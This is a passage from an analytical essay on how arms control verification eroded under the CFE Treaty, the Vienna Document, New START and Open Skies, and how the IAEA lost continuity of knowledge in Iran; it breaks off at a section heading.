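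Access did not depend on a state keeping to its weapons limits either. Azerbaijan, which was in conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, declared over 300 more tanks and artillery pieces than the treaty allowed. Inspectors could not make it give up the excess weapons, but it kept declaring them and admitting inspectors.

As late as 2023, American officials said that they were still carrying out the treaty toward Belarus, although it was supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Poland had stopped applying parts of the treaty to Belarus that March. A treaty between two states could hardly have continued after one of them stopped carrying it out, but this one had 30 parties, and the remaining 29 had their own reasons to go on, including an interest in the forces of Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus and Moldova. But NATO governments were most worried about Russia's army, which their inspectors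 could no longer visit under the treaty.

### The Vienna Document

NATO governments still had some access to Russian forces through the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures first agreed in 1990 and last reissued in 2011. Under it, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange information on their forces every year, accept some inspections, and give notice of exercises involving more than 9,000 troops. Other states may send observers once an exercise exceeds 13,000 troops. The document could replace part of the treaty's transparency, but it sets no ceilings on weapons.

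Other voluntary exchanges filled some gaps. For example, the State Department concluded from figures Russia supplied to the Global Exchange of Military Information that Russia had almost certainly moved the equipment of two units into Abkhazia and South Ossetia, Georgia's breakaway regions.

NATO states complained that Russia avoided observers by splitting large exercises into parts that each stayed under 13,000 troops. The arrangement then failed in stages as Russia massed forces around Ukraine, as Davis, in *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*, recounts:

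- In April 2021, Ukraine used the document to call a meeting about the buildup. Russia reportedly stayed away, but in May it admitted Swiss inspectors to the Voronezh and Belgorod regions.
- In January 2022, Russia refused a Latvian inspection in the Bryansk and Smolensk regions, reportedly because of COVID-19.
- In February, it missed a 48-hour deadline to answer Ukraine's questions about its troops and did not attend two OSCE meetings called to discuss them. It invaded on February 24.

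Since then Russia has taken no part in the document's data exchange or inspections, Rosa Hernández reported in September 2023. Davis judges that the document helped draw attention to the buildup but could not reverse it. This seems fair, and the refusals were also a kind of warning. Foreign officers nevertheless had some access to Russian forces under the document for fourteen years after Russia stopped admitting them under the treaty. Each visit required less of Russia than a treaty inspection did, and the document set no ceilings, so Russia's objection to the treaty's limits did not apply to it.

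### Withdrawal in 2023 and the suspensions that followed

Russia notified the depositary on June 9, 2023, that it would withdraw, and the withdrawal took effect on November 7. Russia repeated its complaints about NATO enlargement and the adapted treaty, and called Finland's entry into NATO the "last straw". The NATO states announced on November 7 that they would suspend the treaty. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, President Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2023), said that the United States would suspend its obligations toward every other party on December 7.

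The United States had told Russia in 2007 that the treaty did not provide for suspension. Now it suspended the treaty too, but on a different ground. In its note to the depositary, it invoked the rule in Article 62, arguing that Russia's war and withdrawal together were a fundamental change of circumstances. The war fits that rule well, since the treaty's purpose was to prevent one. The withdrawal fits less easily, because the parties had foreseen that a member might leave and had provided for it in Article XIX. The United States accepted in the same note that Russia's withdrawal was consistent with that article.

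Some allies made a legal argument closer to Russia's in 2007. Germany, Denmark and Iceland also cited changed circumstances, but they gave 150 days' notice, the period the treaty sets for withdrawal. Germany said that extraordinary events had harmed its "supreme interests", using the wording of the withdrawal clause. These governments had much better reasons than Russia had, but they too relied on a clause that does not mention suspension.

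Suspension did little to bring Russia back to the treaty. Russia could have resumed participation at any time without a new ratification, but by late 2010 its officials were saying that they would consider only the adapted treaty and no longer thought the original one served Russia's security.

However, Russia's suspension probably gave the other parties more time. The NATO states kept carrying out the treaty among themselves and toward Belarus for more than twenty months after the invasion of 2022. They announced their own suspension only on the day Russia formally left, and for several of them it took effect in 2024. Russia's conduct under the treaty hardly changed that day, since it had admitted no inspectors under it for almost sixteen years, but NATO governments could no longer justify staying bound by a treaty to which Russia did not belong. If Russia had withdrawn outright in 2007,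 the inspections in Belarus and the Caucasus might have ended much earlier, though without a war in Ukraine the allies might also have chosen to carry on.

The United States, France, Italy and Iceland said they had suspended the treaty instead of withdrawing so that they could resume it later. American officials said that states could still exchange data voluntarily (Giveh and Kimball, 2023, *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty*). Belarus, which had suspended the treaty toward Poland and the Czech Republic in October 2023, citing Article 60, extended the suspension to every party in June 2024. Kazakhstan suspended the treaty in December 2025. The depositary's record now lists suspensions by every state that remained after Russia left except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine, or 26 of 29, and it lists no state that has resumed.

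## How New START lost its inspections, data exchanges and limits

The other parties to the CFE Treaty kept carrying it out after Russia stopped. New START had only two parties, but it also broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023, while the limits on weapons stayed in force until the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. For the treaty's last three years, both governments said they were respecting the limits, but neither could fully check the other's compliance.

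### How the parts supported one another

Each side's 18 yearly inspections consisted of ten Type One visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight Type Two visits. According to Liang and Kimball's *New START on the Brink* (2026), New START was the first treaty that let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. START I had assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher, which gave an upper limit but not necessarily the true number.

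At a missile or submarine base, the hosts first declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a single warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted the reentry vehicles on it. The hosts could cover them to hide their design, but inspectors still had to be able to tell how many there were, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

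Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year in this way, out of several hundred. If a state secretly put extra warheads on one in ten of its missiles and inspectors chose missiles at random, they would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in ten counts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Over three years and thirty counts, the chance would rise to 96 percent. The real odds depended on which bases the inspectors visited, but a state that cheated would have had to consider the risk of being caught.

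Every March and September, each side also gave the other its total number of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine-based missiles, and the number at each base. Between these exchanges, each side notified the other when a missile went into storage or a submarine began long maintenance. Their warheads then no longer counted as deployed, so the notices helped each side follow the other's warhead numbers.

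The treaty also provided for an exchange of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, on up to five launches a year. The parties had to agree on the number of launches each year in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year, so they could not exchange telemetry without the commission.

Each side also had to exhibit new types of weapon. In the first year, Russia showed its RS-24 mobile missile, and the United States showed two types of bomber and a submarine converted to carry cruise missiles, according to U.S. State Department slides. Over the nine full treaty years before the pandemic, the inspection quotas allowed the two sides a total of 324 visits.

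### From a pandemic pause to a refusal

In March 2020, the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19, but they kept exchanging data and notifications. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, Presidents Biden and Putin extended it for five years, even though inspections were still paused.

Inspections had lapsed before, during the 14 months between START I's expiry in December 2009 and New START's entry into force. That gap did little lasting harm because the two governments spent it negotiating and ratifying the new treaty. By the time the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Washington had broken off strategic stability talks with Moscow.

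American officials said they had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022. In August, Russia refused an American inspection, and on August 8 it told the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) cited a clause of the treaty's protocol that allows such exemptions in "exceptional cases".

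The ministry complained that American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and that American inspectors faced no similar obstacle. It also cited rising COVID-19 infections in the United States, according to Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022). The Arms Control Association reported that Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov added that Russian crews had trouble getting visas and the Americans had tried to inspect without prior notice.

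Russia's complaint about airspace had some basis, since Western governments had closed their skies to Russian aircraft after the invasion. But according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), Russia had not announced a planned inspection since February 25, 2020, so it never tested the American claim that Russian inspectors could come.

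The parties arranged a commission session in Cairo for late November 2022, where treaty experts might have solved the problems with flights and visas. Russia called it off a day before it was due to start, saying the decision came from "the political level". The protocol required a meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule. It now cited American rhetoric and actions over the war in Ukraine, as Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts, and the commission had no way to resolve that dispute.

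On January 31, 2023, the State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing to admit inspectors and to meet in the commission. By then, there had been no inspections for almost three years.

### The suspension and the American response

Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending the treaty, and Russia formally notified the United States a week later. He said Russia would resume it only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Neither condition concerned how the treaty worked, and the second depended on governments that were not parties to it.

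Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28. It said it would still observe the treaty's central limits on warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers. Much as it had argued about the CFE Treaty, the United States replied on March 14 that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound. It also proposed an emergency session of the commission, which Russia rejected.

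The United States then withdrew its own cooperation in two steps:

- On March 30, after confirming that Russia would not send its twice-yearly data, it withheld its own.
- On June 1, it stopped sending treaty notifications and said it would provide no telemetry. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and the standing clearances for their aircraft.

American officials called these steps proportionate countermeasures and offered to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance. On May 15, they also published the total numbers of American warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers, which gave Russia a small part of the data they had withheld. Russia did not return to compliance, just as it had not returned to the CFE Treaty. The allies had waited almost four years before taking countermeasures under that treaty, but the two sides ended their remaining New START exchanges in about three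 months.

### What satellites could still show

Countries can count missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but they generally cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Losing inspections therefore weakened verification of the warhead limit more than verification of the limits on launchers and bombers.

In March 2022, Russia declared 526 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700, and 1,474 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. To exceed the missile and bomber limit, Russia would have had to deploy 175 more of them, which American satellites would probably have noticed. It could have exceeded the warhead limit by adding 77 warheads to missiles already in place.

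In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department stated with "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it also concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that this judgment rested on national technical means, since there had been no inspections.

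The department called the possible excess a serious compliance concern but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security. It also conceded that data exchanges and inspections would not have removed all uncertainty about Russia's warheads. In 2024, remote collection therefore still met the American standard of effective verification, which requires timely warning of a militarily significant violation.

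This might not have lasted, because analysts were comparing new satellite images with aging declarations and had no commission where they could ask about anything odd. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that in three consecutive reports the United States could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. In December 2024, Russia repeated that it intended to respect the limits but declined to discuss the American concerns or supply information that might allay them.

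Russia faced a similar problem with American missiles. It could use its own satellites and the totals that the United States had published in 2023, but it could no longer check those totals at American bases. In February 2026, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that Russia had "reasons to believe" the United States would keep to the limits for the foreseeable future, but he did not claim to have verified this.

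### Why both sides kept to the limits

Neither side gave up much by keeping to the limits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both had planned how to modernize their forces on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's levels. Both also had spare warheads and missiles with room to carry them, so each could respond to a buildup by the other by adding warheads to existing missiles, which is known as uploading.

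The federation estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though this would take a lot of time and labor. It could realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines over many months, as each one returned to port. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The first state to break the limits might have gained a temporary lead, but it would have given its rival a reason to break them too.

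The United States could add warheads fastest by loading nuclear weapons onto its bombers. This would not have broken New START's warhead limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Loading the bombers would take days or weeks, and the federation estimates that up to 800 weapons are available for them. The limit of 1,550 warheads therefore restrained both sides less than the number suggests, which may have made it easier to keep.

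The suspension also let Russia keep what it gained from the treaty while dropping what it disliked. Russia shut out American inspectors and protested against Western support for Ukraine, while the cap on American forces stayed in place. Russia would have put that cap at risk if it had exceeded the limits itself. This is an inference from Russia's conduct, but it fits the offer Putin made in 2025.

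### The argument over a "zombie extension"

Thomas Wright, who directed strategic planning at the National Security Council under Biden, described the treaty after 2023 as a "zombie extension". He argued that the United States should not have observed the limits without demanding the return of inspections, because arms control means little without verification (RFE/RL, *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms As Treaty With Russia Expires*, 2026). A piece published by the Atlantic Council (2026) argued that extending the limits made no sense when Washington could not verify Russian compliance and would probably soon face China as a second nuclear equal.

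On the other side, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) took the lack of evidence of large-scale breaches as a sign that even a weakened treaty had "political and practical value". Each government still expected the other to comply, and this influenced its own behavior. Another year of limits, even without full verification, would have preserved some predictability and allowed more time for talks.

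Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, also supported another year of the treaty's limits. She told a Senate committee in February 2026 that if the United States started a race to upload warheads, Russia might get ahead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era* reported that she also argued an extra year would not interfere with American preparations for China's buildup.

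Before New START expired, Russia Matters, a Harvard-based project, collected the views of experts from several countries. Most thought the treaty's transparency mattered more than its numerical limits, but a majority still favored keeping the limits for another year.

Wright is right that Russia had less reason to readmit inspectors once the United States had promised to keep to the limits anyway. But a threat to exceed the limits probably would not have reopened Russian bases to inspectors, because Russia had tied its return to the war in Ukraine and could have answered an American buildup by uploading warheads of its own. The American compliance reports also weaken the claim that unverified limits were worthless, since the United States could still rule out the kind of large breach that worried it most. The limits were worth less without inspections, and their value would probably have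 kept falling as the last declarations aged.

### Putin's offer and the treaty's expiry

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so any further restraint had to be informal. On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe the central limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang, 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include verification. Vorontsov (2025), a Russian diplomat, told a United Nations committee that the proposal was meant to prevent an arms race and preserve the status quo.

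Donald Trump said in October that the proposal sounded "like a good idea", but his government did not formally reply. The Arms Control Association's *UN First Committee Gathers as New START Expiry Looms* (2025) reported that Putin said the same month that it would be no "big deal" for Russia if the Americans decided against it. In January, Trump told The New York Times that if the treaty expired, "it expires", and that he would make a better one.

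On February 5, 2026, the day the treaty expired, Trump wrote that American experts should work on a new and modernized treaty "rather than extend" New START. The same day, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping to the limits for another six months. A Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

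American officials gave two main reasons for seeking a different agreement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had made the treaty unworkable by suspending it, and that China's growing arsenal had made a two-country treaty obsolete. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, also objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. The treaty had never covered China or those weapons, so restoring inspections would have resolved only the complaint about the suspension.

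Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Later that month, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, was asked about a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep to the limits and said he knew of none, according to *State Department Official*. DiNanno had already said that the United States could expand its forces if the president ordered it. After the treaty ended, the limits therefore rested for a time on a conditional Russian promise that had no set duration and that the United States had not agreed to match.

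### Launch notices and risk-reduction centers

The United States and Russia continued some exchanges throughout. A 1988 agreement requires each country to notify the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major strategic exercises. When the United States stopped sending New START notifications in June 2023, it said it would keep sending the notices required by these older agreements.

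A New START notification that a missile had moved helped the other side check a limit, so withholding it was a way to penalize a rival. A launch notice, by contrast, mainly protects the sender, because it makes the other side less likely to mistake a test for an attack. It also reveals little that the other side's early-warning sensors would not detect anyway. A government therefore has good reasons to keep sending launch notices during a quarrel. Separate agreements cover these notices, so the end of New START did not affect them legally.

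The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which operate around the clock and had carried the treaty's notifications, also stayed open. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used them to assure the Kremlin that the heightened US alert was not aimed at Russia. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that both countries were still carrying out a range of Cold War risk-reduction measures nine months after New START expired. These measures lower the risk of misunderstanding, but they don't provide a count of deployed warheads.

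### The declaration of November 2026

Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", words Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. They also announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration set out no steps toward limiting their arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

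Much of the declaration was not new. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the formula in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The five had also held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the declaration useful but "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

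China's position may have changed in one respect. Beijing had long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia made deep cuts, and it had broken off earlier talks with Washington over arms sales to Taiwan. Xi did not repeat the demand for cuts in the statement he released before the meeting. This left open the possibility of talks, but it is too early to treat the omission as a new policy.

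The European Council on Foreign Relations analysis suggests that the United States, Russia and China start with a three-way agreement to notify each other of launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, and China voluntarily notified Washington before it test-fired missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also open its own risk-reduction center. More ambitiously, each country could voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the New START figure, which China would be unlikely to reach even if it filled all its launchers. Satellites could help check this limit much better than they could check a warhead limit, but the analysis warns that the arrangement could become unstable without formal verification.

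## Unequal value of access and the exits from Open Skies

When New START inspections stopped, the United States and Russia could both fall back on satellites, but most parties to the Treaty on Open Skies had none. That treaty, signed in 1992 and in force since 2002, let 34 states fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces and activities. The United States left it in November 2020 and Russia followed in December 2021.

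All the parties had the same kinds of rights, but a right to inspect is worth more to a party that has no other source of information. When the United States signed the treaty, most analysts agreed that the flights would add little to what it already learned from its satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Former Secretary of State George Shultz said that for most other parties the flights were "their only means" of easing security concerns with timely overhead images (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2017).

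The earlier inequality, in which a state stays in a regime if B > p × L, can illustrate the effect. Suppose two states have the same rights and the same suspicions. For each, a year of flights yields information worth 10, and the expected loss from admitting foreign aircraft, p × L, is 3. A state without satellites gains the full 10 and stays. If the other state's satellites already supply 8 of the 10, it gains only 2 from the flights and leaves.

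This calculation leaves out some of what the United States gained. Allies who could see for themselves were less likely to misread a Russian move and start a crisis that drew in the United States. Davis also points out in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that satellites follow fixed orbits and have trouble with clouds.

### How an observation flight worked

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) sets out the procedure in detail:

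1. Each autumn the parties negotiate who may fly over whom in the following year. Any two parties have equal rights to fly over each other, and no party may make more flights in total than it has to accept. The United States had a quota of 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus jointly, while the other parties had 12 or fewer.
2. The observing party gives the host at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives and informs all the other parties at the same time.
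3. The team then submits a route, which may pass over any point in the country but must stay 10 kilometers from the border of a state outside the treaty. The host has four hours to accept the route or propose changes, and the flight starts at least 24 hours after the team submits it.
4. The aircraft carries only agreed sensors of types that every party can buy commercially. Its cameras may be sharp enough to separate objects 30 centimeters apart, but no sharper. Officers from the host country fly along and watch the sensor operators.
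5. Both sides watch the crew seal the film or tape, and each gets a set of the images. Any other party may request copies.

The host might also insist on supplying the aircraft. Most parties had no suitable equipment of their own, according to the OSCE, so they borrowed aircraft or joined another state's mission.

### Complaints on both sides

The United States objected to three Russian restrictions and to the way Russia used its own flights. Some restrictions did more damage than others. A restriction blocks verification if it keeps observers from seeing something of military importance while it is still there. One that only makes flights shorter, costlier or more tiring is an irritant.

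The longest dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily militarized Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometers, although flights from the same airfield could otherwise cover 5,500 kilometers. Russia said that a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. Andrei Kelin, the Russian ambassador in London, argued in RUSI's *Open Skies Clouded by Sham and Ambiguity* that one flight could still observe 77 to 98 percent of the region. American officials replied that the treaty did not allow a separate limit for one region, and both governments cited the same decision by the treaty's commission as support. By Kelin's figures, one flight could miss almost a quarter of Kaliningrad, but a second could cover much of the rest. The limit was therefore mostly an irritant, though a more serious one for states allowed few flights. In February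 2020 Russia let a joint Estonian, Lithuanian and American flight cover 505 kilometers.

Since 2010 Russia had also refused flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, the Georgian regions it recognizes as independent. It relied on the treaty's rule about the borders of non-parties. The United States and other parties answered that both regions belong to Georgia, which is a party. Kelin said that the closed strip made up 0.02 percent of Russian territory and that aircraft could photograph it from outside. The treaty's camera rules support the second claim, since they provide for coverage up to 50 kilometers on each side of the flight path.

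The border strip hid little, but the dispute over it did more harm than any other. Georgia could not accept the restriction without conceding something about its own borders, and in 2012 it banned all Russian observation flights. The ban did block verification, because it closed the entire country to Russia. The dispute also affected quotas, which the commission sets by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The treaty keeps the previous year's quotas in force when the parties cannot agree. Even so, according to Davis, the dispute prevented agreement on quotas in 2018, and no regular flights took place anywhere that year.

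The clearest case of blocked verification affected only one part of one mission. In September 2019, an American and Canadian team flew over Russia during a major exercise called Tsentr. Russian officials had signed the team's route, but air traffic controllers then refused the part that passed near the exercise, citing a flight restriction below 27,000 feet. The team offered to fly at 37,000 feet, and Russia refused again. Kelin defended the decision on safety grounds and noted that Russia had offered another time, but that was after the exercise, when there would have been much less to see.

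The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* reported that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also alleged that Russia "appears to use" its Open Skies images to plan attacks on critical infrastructure with conventional missiles. He was objecting to what access revealed, which is an example of the transparency–security trade-off. RUSI's *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures* treated the charge as less serious because Russia could collect similar images in other ways. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the view that satellites made the flights redundant for the United States, since Russia has satellites too.

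Russia also had complaints. In 2017 the United States answered the Russian restrictions by limiting flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometers and ending overnight stays at some of the air bases that Russian crews used. American officials called these steps reversible and consistent with the treaty, but Russia responded by limiting American crews' use of its airfields. Kelin made two minor complaints, that the Hawaii limit should have been at least 1,160 kilometers and that the loss of rest stops in Alaska stretched a crew's working day to as much as 16 hours. He also compared Kaliningrad with Alaska, where he said American limits let observers see as little as 2.7 percent of the territory. The comparison is misleading because Alaska is more than a hundred times larger, and any single flight would see only a small part of it.

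Other parties also restricted flights. Turkey, for example, refused some near its border with Syria, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taking Stock of the Treaty on Open Skies*.

### The American exit

Pompeo announced on May 21, 2020, that the United States would leave Open Skies. The treaty requires six months' notice but, unlike the CFE Treaty and New START, does not require a departing state to claim that extraordinary events have harmed its supreme interests. The withdrawal took effect on November 22, although Congress considered that the administration had not complied with American law.

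Russia's conduct does not fully explain the timing. Two of the three restrictions dated from 2010 and 2014, but the State Department did not formally find Russia in violation in its public reports until the 2018 edition, the first drafted entirely under the Trump administration. According to VCDNP's *Making a Better Open Skies Treaty*, the analyst Peter Jones argued that the parties could have resolved their disputes in the treaty's commission.

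The unequal value of access also doesn't explain the timing, since the United States had satellites throughout its 18 years in the treaty. As recently as May 2018, Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that staying was in the national interest. Because the flights had little value to the United States, it gave up little by leaving once the administration's policy had changed.

It may also help explain why the next administration did not rejoin the treaty. Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but in March 2021 the State Department told allies that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which was a lot of political effort for images that the United States could mostly get elsewhere.

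European governments had the same complaints about Russia but more reason to stay. In May 2020, twelve of them, including ten NATO members, said that they shared the American concerns, regretted the American decision to withdraw and would continue to carry out the treaty. The value of access does not fully explain who signed this statement. France signed although it has reconnaissance satellites, while Poland and the three Baltic states did not, although they border Russia and had much to gain from independent observation. These four may have been reluctant to criticize the ally they relied on most for defense, but none of them left the treaty.

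### What Russia wanted from the remaining parties

Russian officials considered the treaty lopsided even before the United States left. NATO members do not fly over one another, so Russia accepted more missions than anyone else, over 500 by Kelin's count. Any treaty member could also request the images from another member's flight, so one allied flight over Russia could provide images to the whole alliance. Russia had few partners whose flights over NATO territory could supply it with images.

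The American exit made this worse for Russia. In October 2020 the parties let Russia move the flights it had planned over the United States to Europe, so it kept the same number of flights but could no longer observe the United States. The United States might still receive images of Russia from its allies, and so keep part of the treaty's benefit without admitting Russian aircraft.

A group of 16 retired European commanders and defense ministers, including a former head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, had warned of the opposite imbalance, in which Russia could still fly over American forces in Europe but the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Which side gained depended largely on whether the allies shared their images.

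Article IX of the treaty makes images available to the parties and restricts their use to the treaty's purposes, but it does not expressly forbid a party to pass them to a state that has left. In November 2020 Russia therefore asked for written guarantees that the remaining parties would neither share data with the United States nor close American bases in Europe to Russian flights, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*.

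The dispute then moved quickly, as Graef, in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, recounts:

- On December 11, Russia submitted a draft decision on data security to the treaty's commission, which planned to discuss it on January 25.
- On December 17, President Putin said that allied flights would "make everything available to our US partners".
- On December 22, without waiting for the commission, Russia demanded that the other parties accept its draft in legally binding form by January 1.
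- On December 30, 16 European states rejected the demand but offered to keep talking.
- On January 15, 2021, Russia announced that it would begin the process of withdrawal.

When Russia announced its withdrawal, its Foreign Ministry said the American exit had "significantly upended the balance of interests" (Panorama.am, *Russia withdraws from Open Skies Treaty after US exit*, 2021). Russia was reasonably concerned that US allies would pass data from their flights to Washington. A promise not to do so would have done little to relieve that concern. Inspectors can check whether a missile is in its silo, but Russia had no practical way to check whether an allied officer had copied a file and sent it. It would have had to trust the allies' word just as it was accusing them of bad faith.

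The ten-day deadline also suggests Russia did not expect to get the guarantees. After January, it said it might reconsider if the United States clearly signaled its return, so regaining access to American territory seems to have mattered more to Russia than the guarantees. On May 27, 2021, the Biden administration told Russia it would not rejoin. Russia gave formal notice on June 18 and left on December 18, about two months before it invaded Ukraine.

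Russia also lost relatively little by leaving. Antonov, its ambassador in Washington, had written in *America's Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty Undermines Euro-Atlantic Security* that Russia's own technical means could replace most of the data from the flights. He valued the treaty mainly as a way to build confidence and keep up a dialogue. The parties without satellites could not replace the data they lost. They also had little to offer Russia to make it stay, because they could open their own territory to Russian aircraft but could not restore its flights over the United States.

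### What the other 32 parties still do

The treaty remains in force among 32 states, whose representatives still meet in Vienna, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, but they no longer have the access most of them wanted. The parties had made 1,500 flights by October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), and Graef estimates that almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus. More than half of Canada's flights had gone over those two countries.

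With Russia gone, NATO members had fewer countries worth flying over. Graef expected their interest to shift to Belarus, Ukraine and perhaps Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but Belarus planned no flights for 2022 and would accept none, and Ukraine was soon at war. At the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on quotas for 2022. Only eight states had certified aircraft with sensors. One of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying, and Sweden had decided to stop leasing its aircraft to others. Carnegie Endowment (2021) had predicted that flights among the remaining parties would reduce the treaty to a "symbolic function".

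The Russian Foreign Ministry had said that Belarus would leave with Russia, but Belarus stayed. According to Belarus.by, a Belarusian diplomat told the treaty's fifth review conference, held in Vienna in October 2025, that his country still took part in the commission and its working groups. The German foreign ministry's disarmament report for 2025 still has a table for the year's activities under the treaty.

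## Loss of continuous knowledge in Iran

If Open Skies flights over Russia resumed, the first would show nearly as much as one did in 2019, because each set of photographs is useful on its own. But nuclear inspections depend on earlier ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can rely on an old measurement only while it has continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material has been. The agency has lost most of that record in Iran since 2021.

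### Why a gap remains after inspectors return

Inspectors who return after a gap can count what the host shows them, but they cannot tell from the count alone whether the host is showing them everything. If they measured a stock before the gap, they can compare it with the current stock and ask the host to explain any difference, but they have no earlier figure for goods that a factory made during the gap.

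Both problems have arisen in Iran. In September 2025, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called for urgent action on the agency's lost knowledge of Iran's uranium. It also said the agency could never restore its knowledge of Iran's centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons use about 90 percent.

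Suppose Iran built 500 centrifuges in 2023 and put them in a warehouse. Inspectors who returned to the enrichment plants could count every machine there and learn nothing about those 500. Workshop records might help, but Iran would have controlled them throughout the gap in monitoring and could have altered them.

### What the 2015 deal added

Iran has had an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974. It must report its nuclear material, supply design information on its facilities and let inspectors check both. In 2015, Iran agreed to much closer monitoring in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in return for relief from sanctions. The additions included:

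- Wider access: Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places and requires more information. It also had to supply design information as soon as it decided to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.
- Oversight of centrifuge parts: Cameras and seals covered the equipment that made rotor tubes, the spinning part of a centrifuge, and bellows, the flexible joints in some rotors.
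- Enrichment monitors: These devices measured the enrichment level of uranium gas as it flowed through a plant's pipes.
- Oversight of raw materials: Inspectors followed uranium ore concentrate, the product of uranium mines and mills, and checked the production of heavy water, which some reactors need.

The deal also set deadlines for settling disputes over access. In 2025, the agency put the cost of this extra work at €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from contributions outside its regular budget.

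A secret enrichment plant would need uranium and centrifuges that inspectors did not know about. Ordinary safeguards mainly cover nuclear material at declared facilities. The extra monitoring also covered uranium ore before it reached those facilities and centrifuge parts before they were assembled, so Iran would have had to hide more steps to build such a plant.

### How the monitoring shrank before the war

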